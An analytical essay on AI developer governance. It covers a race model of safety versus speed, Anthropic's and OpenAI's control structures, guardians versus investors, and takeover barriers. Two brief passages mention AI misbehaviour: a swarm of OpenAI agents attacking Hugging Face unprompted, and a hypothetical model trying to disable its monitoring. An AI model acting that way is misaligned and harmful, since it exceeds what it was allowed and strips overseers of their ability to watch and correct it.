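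Employees can also push companies towards caution. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits join the company because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. This is an employer's own account of why people want to work for it, but competition for staff could plausibly improve safety in this way.

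*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers how to pay superstakeholders without giving them a reason to favour risk. A developer could grant them a number of shares that depends on whether it meets safety targets, typically over three years. A board that had already drifted from its mission could not be trusted to judge whether the targets had been met, so the chapter suggests an outside referee similar to the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board. Three years may also be too short, because some hazards will appear much later, but few researchers would accept a job that paid them decades from now.

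Alternatively, a developer could borrow money and pay its staff and suppliers in cash. Scholars have proposed bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and cheap loans that turn into shares if it abandons its mission. Under both, existing shareholders would lose money if the company drifted from its mission. But lenders would have to accept lower returns for the sake of the mission, and there may not be enough who are willing. OpenAI gave a similar reason for changing its structure, saying that donations and capped-profit investments could not cover its costs.

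### How a race between developers raises the risk

Developers may also neglect safety because they fear losing to each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

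A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and *1 − e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Commercial rivals would have high enmity if they expected the winner to take most of the market. *µ* determines how much skill matters. When *µ* is low, a weak team can easily win by cutting back on safety, and when *µ* is high, the most capable team will usually win anyway.

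Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If all *n* teams choose the same level of safety, each has a *1/n* chance of winning.

Suppose one team reduces its safety by a small amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε/µ*. Winning is worth *es* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so this raises its expected payoff by *esε/µ*. But it is also more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε/n*. The two effects balance when *s = µ/(en)*. If *µ/(en)* is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

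With more teams, each is less likely to win if it stays careful, so it has less to lose by taking risks. If *µ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%, while five teams each choose 0.2 and the chance rises to 80%.

Knowing rivals' capabilities can make teams less careful. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams cut safety the most. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leading team chooses its safety level according to how far ahead it is. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team. In equilibrium, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To catch up, the second team would have to drop its own safety level to 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3. It can get the same payoff by letting the leader win, which gives it a 60% chance of receiving 0.5. If the leader were any more careful,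 the second team would have a reason to overtake it.

The formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

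Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row, but not in every case. If *µ* is 4, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. If the teams also knew each other's capabilities, the risk would rise from 12% with two teams to 27% with five. That assumption is probably closer to today's AI industry, where developers publish test results and can try one another's products.

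In the race model, merging teams usually reduces the risk of disaster, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging it. A takeover might therefore make a disaster less likely even if the buyer became no more careful, provided the merged company kept up its safety work. Shared ownership might also help by reducing enmity. Google competes with Anthropic but owns part of it, so it loses less when Anthropic does well. Hart and Zingales cite research on investors who own shares in many competing companies. Managers who served those investors could avoid some damaging rivalry, but they could also exploit the companies' combined monopoly power.

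### Whether safety has to cost speed

In the race model, every increase in safety slows a team down. A reader objected in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, that an AI system needs some safety to work in the real world, so developers would have a reason to provide it anyway.

The risk in the model depends heavily on how much of its score a team loses by being safe. If the model is changed so that a team loses only half a point for each point of safety, the risk falls from 80% to 60% with five teams, no information, and *µ* and *e* both equal to 1. If a team loses only a fifth of a point, all five teams choose complete safety. Real developers probably lose little by working on the everyday reliability that customers want, and more by spending months testing for dangerous abilities.

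The model also assumes that a disaster is no worse for the team that causes it than for everyone else. When *e* is 1, causing a disaster is no worse than losing the race. If the responsible team instead had to pay a penalty as large as the prize for winning, the risk in the no-information case would fall from 80% to 30% with five teams, and from 50% to zero with two. Liability could therefore slow a race, but only if the company survived the disaster with enough money to pay.

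Developers do sometimes hold back. In late September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a new model that had performed poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The same article reports that Altman had signalled that OpenAI would not go ahead with its stock market listing amid mounting safety risks. OpenAI would have been less likely to wait if it had expected to lose everything by releasing second. But AI companies release new models every few months, so a company that delays loses some sales and perhaps its lead, and can try to catch up with its next model. OpenAI may also have feared that a bad release would hurt its business, as people who trust market discipline would expect.

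Hart and Zingales question the common claim that competition drives out good behaviour. Suppose a company makes a million products, which cost $80 each to make carefully and $60 each to make carelessly. If they sell for $100 each, carelessness earns the company an extra $20 million. If competition pushes the price down to $70, a careful company would do better to close, and carelessness earns only $10 million more than closing. If carelessness does $50 million of harm, shareholders would reject it at the higher price only if they gave that harm more than 40% weight, but at the lower price more than 20% would be enough, because they would give up less profit.

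In this example, the careful choice is to shut the company down. Hart and Zingales acknowledge that managers and workers may value the company's survival for its own sake, which could persuade shareholders to choose carelessness if nothing else would save the company.

Hart and Zingales consider a market with only two companies, one of which is already careless and has lower costs. If the other chooses to be careful, it loses its customers to the careless company, which may then do even more damage. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do something harmful if others would do it anyway, and leave the question open. AI developers face the same question when they decide whether to slow down alone.

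### What developers say about slowing down alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called for the industry to improve its models more slowly and warned that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom". He had changed his mind about pacing because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking it to. He feared that a more capable swarm with similar aims could do catastrophic damage.

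Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed on its own only to the first, hosting outside evaluators with much the same access as employees. The second step, in which companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, requires the whole industry to take part. The third requires governments, including authoritarian ones, to agree. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a company slowing down alone would lose some of it.

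Agreements among competitors can also create legal problems. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Since laws take time to pass, he urged companies to begin setting standards together voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Outside evaluators may help make it possible for developers to agree to be more careful. In the race model, teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to take more care than they do in equilibrium, but they do not examine what happens when teams can check each other's safety precautions. A developer has more reason to keep such an agreement if it can confirm that its rivals are keeping it too.

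Anthropic had taken a similar position in June 2026, when it said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). But it would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. After the company dropped an earlier pledge to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that he described the change as a renewed commitment to safety, arguing that a pause by one company would do little good while the others continued.

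Anthropic says in its prospectus that its central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not succeed, Mowshowitz reports. The company also warns that this kind of development could move too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. David Hsu, a Wharton professor, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep pace.

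A long pause might hurt Anthropic's finances as well as its lead, because its computing bills are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that if the company grows more slowly than it expects, its risk of default under its financing agreements could increase.

These statements are evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, or want others to believe, about competition. A company that would rather not slow down has a reason to say it can't slow down alone. A company in the lead may also benefit if everyone slows down together, since its rivals would have less chance to catch up. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives are dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

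Anthropic's conduct also suggests that it can act alone to some extent. It has since begun working with outside evaluators, and Amodei writes in his November essay that it has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. He argues that Anthropic's example puts pressure on other developers to match it, and that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, but he acknowledges that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

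In the same essay, Amodei asks for legislation to control the pace of development and says that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following its principles voluntarily. One of those principles is a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. Such a law would restrict the work that Anthropic has told investors it needs to compete, but it would place the same restriction on Anthropic's rivals.

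## Shielding developers from their investors: the case for and against

Some safety decisions would cost investors money even if courts, insurers and regulators did their jobs well. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic decided that someone other than investors had to be able to make those decisions. In the earlier example of a possible $5 trillion disaster, the owners stood to profit from a testing shortcut that was bad for society on balance. Directors elected by people with no money in the company could refuse that shortcut, which directors elected by the owners have a reason to approve.

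OpenAI's charter states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Explaining its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, Anthropic wrote that it wanted to "supply our directors with the requisite accountability and incentives" to balance investors' interests against its public purpose (quoted in Weiss). Its lawyers reasoned that public benefit corporation law lets directors consider the public but leaves shareholders to elect them, so directors who put the public first can lose their seats. Anthropic reduced this threat by letting people who own no shares elect some of the directors.

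Guardians can also act sooner than the law. A court usually punishes a developer after an accident, and legislation takes years, but directors can see private test results and stop a release within days. Fried and Reiter criticize guardians but accept that guardians could benefit society, because governments have limited ability to regulate a technology that changes so quickly.

According to Fried and Reiter, a company that appoints guardians must believe that it should serve society as well as its owners, that directors chosen by investors won't do this reliably, and that guardians who answer only to themselves can represent society. Most criticism of guardians concerns the last belief.

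### OpenAI since October 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It later set up a company to raise money from investors, with the nonprofit in control and a cap on investors' profits. In late 2024 it announced plans for a new structure that would have moved control from the nonprofit to the company and, reportedly, removed the caps. In April 2025 a group of AI researchers and experts in law and finance, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block the plan, as Weiss recounts. Both states had a say because state attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and based in California.

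OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control but dropped the profit caps. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has had the power to appoint and remove the directors of the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The Foundation began with about 26% of the company's shares and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Its power to choose directors does not depend on the size of this stake, so it can keep control even if new investors reduce its share of the profits.

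When OpenAI's directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the company's mission and ignore shareholders' returns. The ordinary law of public benefit corporations would have them weigh profit as well. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set this condition in a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, set it in a memorandum of understanding.

The conditions also let the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee order extra precautions or stop a release, even if the model falls within the company's own limits on risk. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to how it is governed.

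The main weakness is that the two boards overlap. When the new structure took effect, almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The conditions gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two, including Kolter, served only on the Foundation's board. But two directors cannot outvote the others, and people who have just approved a release as company directors are unlikely to use their Foundation votes to remove themselves from the company's board for approving it.

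The attorneys general give OpenAI's guardians an outside supervisor, which Anthropic's Trust lacks. They can go to court if the Foundation neglects its charitable purpose. But they depend on OpenAI for most of what they know about its models, and they have priorities besides safety. Bonta also obtained a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California.

### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which it describes on the cover of its prospectus. The public can buy only one of them.

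| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
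| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The Trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic intends the Trust to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to persuade the directors to do it, or replace the directors they elect with people who would.

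The Trust's purpose is broader than safety. Anthropic created it to help ensure that managers responsibly balance the company's goals, including shareholders' returns. Mowshowitz calls it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The board does have a separate safety and risk committee, but neither of its two members made his career in AI research. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article that The Standard carried, identifies them as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

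Because the Trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company, a status meant for companies with a dominant owner. This exempts it from some of the exchange's governance rules, including one that requires independent directors to run the committee that nominates board members. Reuters reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. This allows an executive to help choose candidates for the board that supervises her.

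### Who can overrule the Trust

The Trust's original design allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this provision a failsafe, while Fried and Reiter call it a kill switch. Anthropic did not publish the full details, so outsiders could not tell how many investors would have to agree.

Mowshowitz reads the share structure in the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the Trust if they act together. The kill switch therefore still exists in some form, but insiders can now use it. The founders appear to need the employees' support, which gives the Trust some protection if the two groups disagree.

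It is less certain that outside investors can still remove the Trust on their own. The cover of the prospectus doesn't mention such a power, although a summary might leave it out. If a vote on the Trust followed the rules for general matters, public investors could not win it without the founders, because the Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the votes. Outside investors could remove the Trust against the founders' wishes only if Anthropic counted their votes separately.

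Reuters reports that Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the Trust's special stock disappears or passes to someone not bound by the company's mission. The directors would still have to follow rules about the company's public benefit purpose, but the public would lose the independent trustees who could replace directors for neglecting those rules.

### Whether guardians will do too little

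Most critics expect guardians to give way to investors. Fried and Reiter attribute this to the guardians' mission, which is too open-ended to measure and reward. A board can pay a chief executive more when profits rise, but it has no similar way to pay a trustee for preventing a disaster that might never have happened. A trustee who resists investors gains nothing and may be blamed if the company runs short of money.

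Investors often attach conditions to the money that guardians need. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If the board delayed a model for safety reasons and Anthropic missed a target as a result, the company could lose investment as well as sales. Google doesn't need votes to withhold the money, and SoftBank didn't need them to press OpenAI to remove the profit cap.

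Lenders can also restrict guardians' choices. The chipmaker Broadcom's notes, which help to finance Anthropic's chips, charge 9% interest that is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If the full $42 billion were outstanding for a year, the debt would grow by about $3.8 billion. Anthropic would owe this whether or not the board had let it release its latest model.

Weiss describes this kind of informal control, which founders can also have. A guardian may have the votes to dismiss a chief executive but decide not to because investors and engineers would leave with him. If a careful developer collapses and a careless one takes its customers, the public may be worse off than if the guardian had compromised. More principled guardians would therefore still have to choose between compromising and risking the developer's collapse.

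Anthropic's cash reserves would probably let its directors refuse an investor's demands for a while. OpenAI's Foundation has stronger formal powers over safety than Anthropic's Trust, but it may find them harder to use because OpenAI needs new funding much sooner.

Weiss also doubts that guardians are competent to make the decisions their supporters want to give them. As outsiders, they may overlook a hazard that an insider would recognise. For example, a company might report that a model followed instructions in 99% of trials. An engineer who had read the other 1% might know that the model had tried to disable its monitoring. A guardian who saw only the summary could approve the release in good faith.

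This objection carries less weight when everyone knows about the hazard and the dispute is over whether to pay to reduce it. Guardians don't need to understand a model better than its engineers to refuse a release that the engineers consider dangerous. Companies can also give guardians better information. Kolter is an AI researcher and can attend OpenAI's board meetings. The outside evaluators that both companies have promised to host could also help, especially if they reported directly to the guardians, so that managers could not choose which findings to pass on.

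Weiss would encourage such structures only if they change decisions that matter for safety and do not drive away so much money and talent that society loses the benefits of the technology. He argues that the best-known examples struggle to meet either condition.

Anthropic's fundraising suggests that its unusual governance did not put off many investors. A smaller company might not be able to attract investors with similar governance, since they may accept Anthropic's for the sake of its growth. Anthropic's investors may also have expected its governance to have little effect on their returns, which is what critics fear.

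### Whether guardians will do too much

Fried and Reiter agree that guardians may do too little, but they warn that guardians may also do too much. A guardian whom investors can't replace may make a costly mistake, and nobody may be able to stop it. Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's.

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and wanted it to serve social causes as well as make a profit. They sold shares to the public in 1984 but kept control through a separate class of stock. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a Ben & Jerry's board controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the company's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever kept control of finances and operations.

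For about twenty years the directors and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. Then in July 2021 the board decided, over Unilever's objections, to announce that it would not renew the licence of the business that sold its ice cream in Israel. The company said publicly that selling its products in the occupied Palestinian territories was inconsistent with its values.

The announcement started a fight that lasted several years. Opponents of the decision boycotted Ben & Jerry's and Unilever, several American states sold their Unilever investments, and an activist investor became involved. The dispute led to lawsuits in the United States and Israel, including three between the independent directors and Unilever. During this period, Unilever's chief executive resigned and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

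The directors also failed to stop the sales. The Israeli business needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew its licence, but in 2022, before the licence ran out, Unilever gave it what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, so decisions by the Ben & Jerry's directors could no longer hurt the rest of the group.

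Fried and Reiter use the term "double trouble" for guardians who harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they wanted. They see this pattern at OpenAI in November 2023, when the directors tried to remove Altman. The attempt put investors at risk and ended with most of those directors gone and Altman back in charge. Some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start possible competitors. Fried and Reiter conclude that investors should be wary of guardians they can't remove, and predict that few companies will choose to have them.

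### What the two failures can prove

Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies Fried and Reiter know of in which guardians can override investors for the sake of a mission that clearly conflicts with profit. Of the three, only Anthropic's investors had a kill switch. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia don't qualify because they have owners with a mission but no outside investors. Hershey and Novo Nordisk have outside investors, but their controlling foundations want much the same things as those investors.

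The failure of both arrangements isn't decisive, since Ben & Jerry's lasted about two decades before it broke down. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that other guardians might work well, even indefinitely. Fried also discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. That doesn't make their account wrong, but it is a reason to compare it with others of the same events.

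It is hard to tell how much the directors' decision cost Unilever. The group's shares also fell sharply in January 2022, when investors learned of its unsuccessful bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. The bid also damaged confidence in the chief executive. A fall in market value during a dispute is at most an upper limit on the harm the dispute caused, and only if nothing else was pushing the price up.

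People also disagree about what the guardians were trying to do. In court papers, Unilever accused the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, of a reckless focus on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, while the directors said the sales violated the company's social mission. At OpenAI, the directors said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Fried and Reiter write only that the directors apparently acted at least partly out of concern for the safety mission. If the directors dismissed Altman mainly because they didn't trust him, an ordinary board might have done the same.

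In both cases the guardians had enough power to start a conflict but not to win it. Unilever controlled Ben & Jerry's operations and bypassed the directors. OpenAI's board could dismiss its chief executive but could not keep the staff without him. The missions suffered because someone with informal control overruled the guardians. This supports Weiss's argument at least as well as it supports the claim that guardians are too powerful.

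The two explanations call for different remedies. If guardians make bad decisions because nobody can remove them, investors need the power to remove them. If guardians fail because others control the money and the staff, they need their own funds, better information and a plan for running the company during a dispute. A power of removal would have let Unilever dismiss the directors sooner, but it would not have helped the directors achieve their mission.

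A kill switch also limits how much investors can lose when guardians protect the public. Investors in a company worth $1 trillion might tolerate a delay that cost them $10 billion, because a campaign to remove the guardians would take effort and could damage the company's reputation. They would be much less likely to tolerate abandoning a dangerous line of research worth $500 billion, even if doing so prevented far greater harm. The switch therefore weakens guardians most when protecting the public would cost investors the most. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, and they don't claim to know whether society would be better off if OpenAI didn't have one.

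They also expect guardians at one or two companies to do the public little good, because rivals will seize the profitable opportunities those companies give up. This argument is most convincing when a rival can soon offer an equally dangerous model. It is weaker when the guarded company is well ahead, or when the danger comes from its own conduct, such as poor security around a model that nobody else has. In these cases a single guardian could still prevent a serious accident.

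### Founders as their own guardians

Founder control is another way to shield a company from investors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's arrangement with those used by Zuckerberg, Musk and the New York Times. Anthropic told investors that its co-founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The company also warned that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' "short, medium or long-term financial interests".

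Weiss's objections about competence and informal control apply less to founders than to outside guardians. Founders know the technology, see test results as they come in and have the loyalty of many employees. A board of outsiders might hesitate to cancel a product if the engineers threatened to leave, but founders who cancelled it would be more likely to keep the engineers.

*Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, a UA.News article citing CNBC, reports that the founders' 50.1% doesn't depend on how much of the company they own and that new shares cannot dilute it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its structure could hinder unwanted mergers, tender offers and attempts by shareholders to remove directors. Investors who wanted the company to release a model that the founders considered dangerous could sell their shares but couldn't vote the founders out.

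Power is less concentrated than in a company with one dominant founder. Each of the seven founders has one vote in Founder LLC, so four must agree on how to use the Class F share. Each holds between 241 million and 245 million ordinary shares, according to figures in Financial Express. But if two founders left and the Class F share stayed in force, three of the remaining five could control a majority of the ordinary votes.

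The drawback is that the founders have a conflict of interest that the trustees were chosen to avoid. They own a great deal of stock, and two of them run the company. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces but does not eliminate their personal gain from a higher share price. Founders can also keep influence over shares they give away. According to Rijo, Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

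Founders may also misjudge a risk for reasons unrelated to money. People who have spent years building a technology may be too confident that they can control it, or that the world is safer if they build it before anyone else. The seven co-founders left OpenAI together and have remained close colleagues. Their shared history helps them resist outside pressure, but it could also make them slow to notice a mistake they all share.

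Investors sometimes push for more caution, and founder control can block that pressure too. At Meta, where founder Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, shareholder activists spent years trying to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted them. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Shareholders with more power might have made Meta act earlier, but most might equally have voted for profit.

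At Anthropic, the Trust is supposed to be the independent check on the founders. It can elect directors who would dismiss Dario Amodei. The founders could not stop it by themselves, on Mowshowitz's reading, but they could with the employees' help, and employees might well side with them in a crisis. The Trust will have more influence once enough founders have left and their special share has expired, but Mowshowitz expects this to happen well after the time when Anthropic expects AI to begin transforming the world. The founders are therefore likely to have the stronger position when the company makes its most dangerous decisions.

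## Whether a buyer can take control of a leading developer

Manne's theory depends on a buyer being able to remove managers against their will. Anthropic's founders could block such a buyer if most of them vote together, and most of the company's main rivals are just as hard to take over.

### Who holds the votes

The position in late 2026 is roughly as follows. Each cost is for buying a whole company at its latest known valuation, before the premium a bidder normally has to add.

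| Developer | Who holds the votes | What would block a bid | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation chooses the directors | The Foundation; state attorneys general | $1.25 trillion |
| Anthropic | The Trust elects most directors; the founders have 50.1% of other votes | The Trust and the founders | $1.1 trillion |
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a majority | The two founders | Trillions of dollars |
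| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg has a majority | Zuckerberg | Over $1 trillion |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Elon Musk dominates | Musk | $1.77 trillion |
| Microsoft | Many shareholders, with one vote per share | Price; competition authorities | Trillions of dollars |
| Mistral (France) | Founders and private investors | The owners; French review of foreign buyers | €11.7 billion in September 2025 |
| DeepSeek (China) | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Liang; the Chinese government | No public price |

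Google DeepMind has no shares of its own, so a bidder would have to buy its parent company, Alphabet, or persuade Alphabet to sell the laboratory. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares none. Google's founders, Page and Brin, own most of the Class B shares and had a little over half of all the votes in 2025. Zuckerberg had about 60% of the votes at Meta, also through ten-vote shares.

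Founders can keep control in this way while owning a small part of the company. If a founder owns 13% of the shares and each carries ten votes, while every other share carries one, he has 60% of the votes. At both companies, ten-vote shares generally turn into one-vote shares when their owner sells them, so a bidder can't simply buy the extra votes.

Zuckerberg may soon be able to sell more of his stock without losing votes. In October 2026 Meta announced that it would give shareholders a new non-voting share for each share they own, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). He could then sell the new shares and keep the old ones. A shareholder has challenged the plan in a Delaware court.

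xAI is now part of SpaceX, which Musk runs. SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June 2026, and The Straits Times reports that the listing concentrated power with him.

Microsoft is the exception because no shareholder holds enough votes to block a bid. But the largest hostile takeover so far, Vodafone's purchase of the German company Mannesmann in 2000, cost roughly $200 billion, a small fraction of Microsoft's value. An investor who wanted to change Microsoft's approach to AI would do better to buy a small stake and ask the other shareholders to elect new directors.

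A bidder who bought every Class A share in Anthropic still could not outvote the founders or replace the directors whom the Trust elects. Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares would gain votes if an unrelated bidder bought them, but the bidder would still not have a majority. Few shares are available to buy, because the company's listing covered about 7% of the shares outstanding and most earlier holders agreed not to sell theirs for up to 180 days, according to The Tech Portal.

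The bidder could try to win over the founders. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that four of the seven would be enough. Money might not persuade them, since they have pledged most of their stock to charity. By Financial Express's figures, their shares were worth about $141 billion at the listing price, so a 30% premium would bring them about an extra $42 billion before they gave any away.

The founders' control could also lapse. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, their special share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A shareholders' votes, so a bidder who owned most of the Class A stock would win the vote. Lichtenberg reports that the special share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL, Anthropic's board would then become staggered, which would slow a bidder down. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so it would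 still elect most of the directors.

Anthropic added the founders' share while it was preparing to go public. The Legal 500 found that the first draft of the prospectus left control with the Trust alone. Other technology companies have made similar choices. Of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to Jay Ritter's figures, cited by Lichtenberg.

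Ritter also found that technology companies with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years of trading, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This is some evidence against the view that managers perform badly unless a takeover threatens them. But the founders of the most promising companies may be the ones who can insist on extra votes, so protection from takeovers may not have improved their returns.

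### Musk's offer for OpenAI

In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered about $97.4 billion for all the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Toberoff (2025), the group's lawyer, set out the terms in a letter to the nonprofit's ten directors. The group expected to pay entirely in cash and did not make the deal conditional on borrowing. It wanted to inspect OpenAI's finances, contracts and business first, and expected to complete the purchase within thirty days of finishing the inspection. The letter did not bind either side to a sale, and it would lapse on 10 May, or earlier if OpenAI refused in writing.

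Musk could not take over OpenAI without the board's consent, although *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk's lawyer sent to OpenAI* (Mathews, 2025) calls his bid hostile. A bidder for an ordinary company can appeal to its shareholders, but a nonprofit has none, so OpenAI's directors could end the bid by rejecting it.

Altman refused at once and offered to buy Twitter, by then Musk's company X, for $9.74 billion (O'Brien, 2025, *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion*). Toberoff said the group would raise its bid and match any other (Capacity Media, *Musk's $97.4bn bid to buy OpenAI falls short*). Four days after the letter, OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the group's offer. Its chair, Bret Taylor, called the bid an attempt by Musk to disrupt his competition.

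Musk presented the bid as a way to return OpenAI to the "open-source, safety-focused force for good it once was", according to SiliconANGLE's *Consortium led by Elon Musk makes $97.4B offer for OpenAI* (2025). Open-sourcing can conflict with safety, because once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't take the model back or stop people from removing its safeguards.

According to O'Brien, Toberoff said the group would turn OpenAI back into a nonprofit research laboratory. But his letter did not include that promise or any commitment to a standard for testing or releasing models. Letters of intent deal mainly with price and procedure, so the buyers might have added such promises later. Still, the directors had no promise they could enforce, and it is hard to see why investment firms would pay billions of dollars for a laboratory that could never pay them a profit.

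The directors also had reason to distrust the buyers, because the first one the letter named was xAI, a competitor. The inspection would have given the group access to OpenAI's records, facilities and staff, and xAI could have learned a great deal from these even if the sale had fallen through.

Musk sought control of OpenAI before he founded xAI. In early 2018 he proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever turned him down, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Fortune (2025) reports that they refused because they didn't want anyone to have that much control.

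A competitor may still be sincere about safety. Combining xAI with OpenAI would have left one fewer team in the race, which usually makes a disaster less likely in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. But OpenAI's directors could not check Musk's motives, so to rely on his stated purpose they would have needed terms that someone other than the buyers could enforce after the sale.

### How the bid affected OpenAI's restructuring

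Musk bid for OpenAI while it was still planning to end the nonprofit's control of the business. A charity's directors must obtain fair value for what they give up. Without a rival offer, OpenAI could have relied largely on its own advisers to value that control. Musk's offer gave the attorneys general another figure to compare with the advisers' valuation. The day after the offer, *Elon Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI could cause problems* (Nolan, 2025) reported that it could cause difficulties for Altman.

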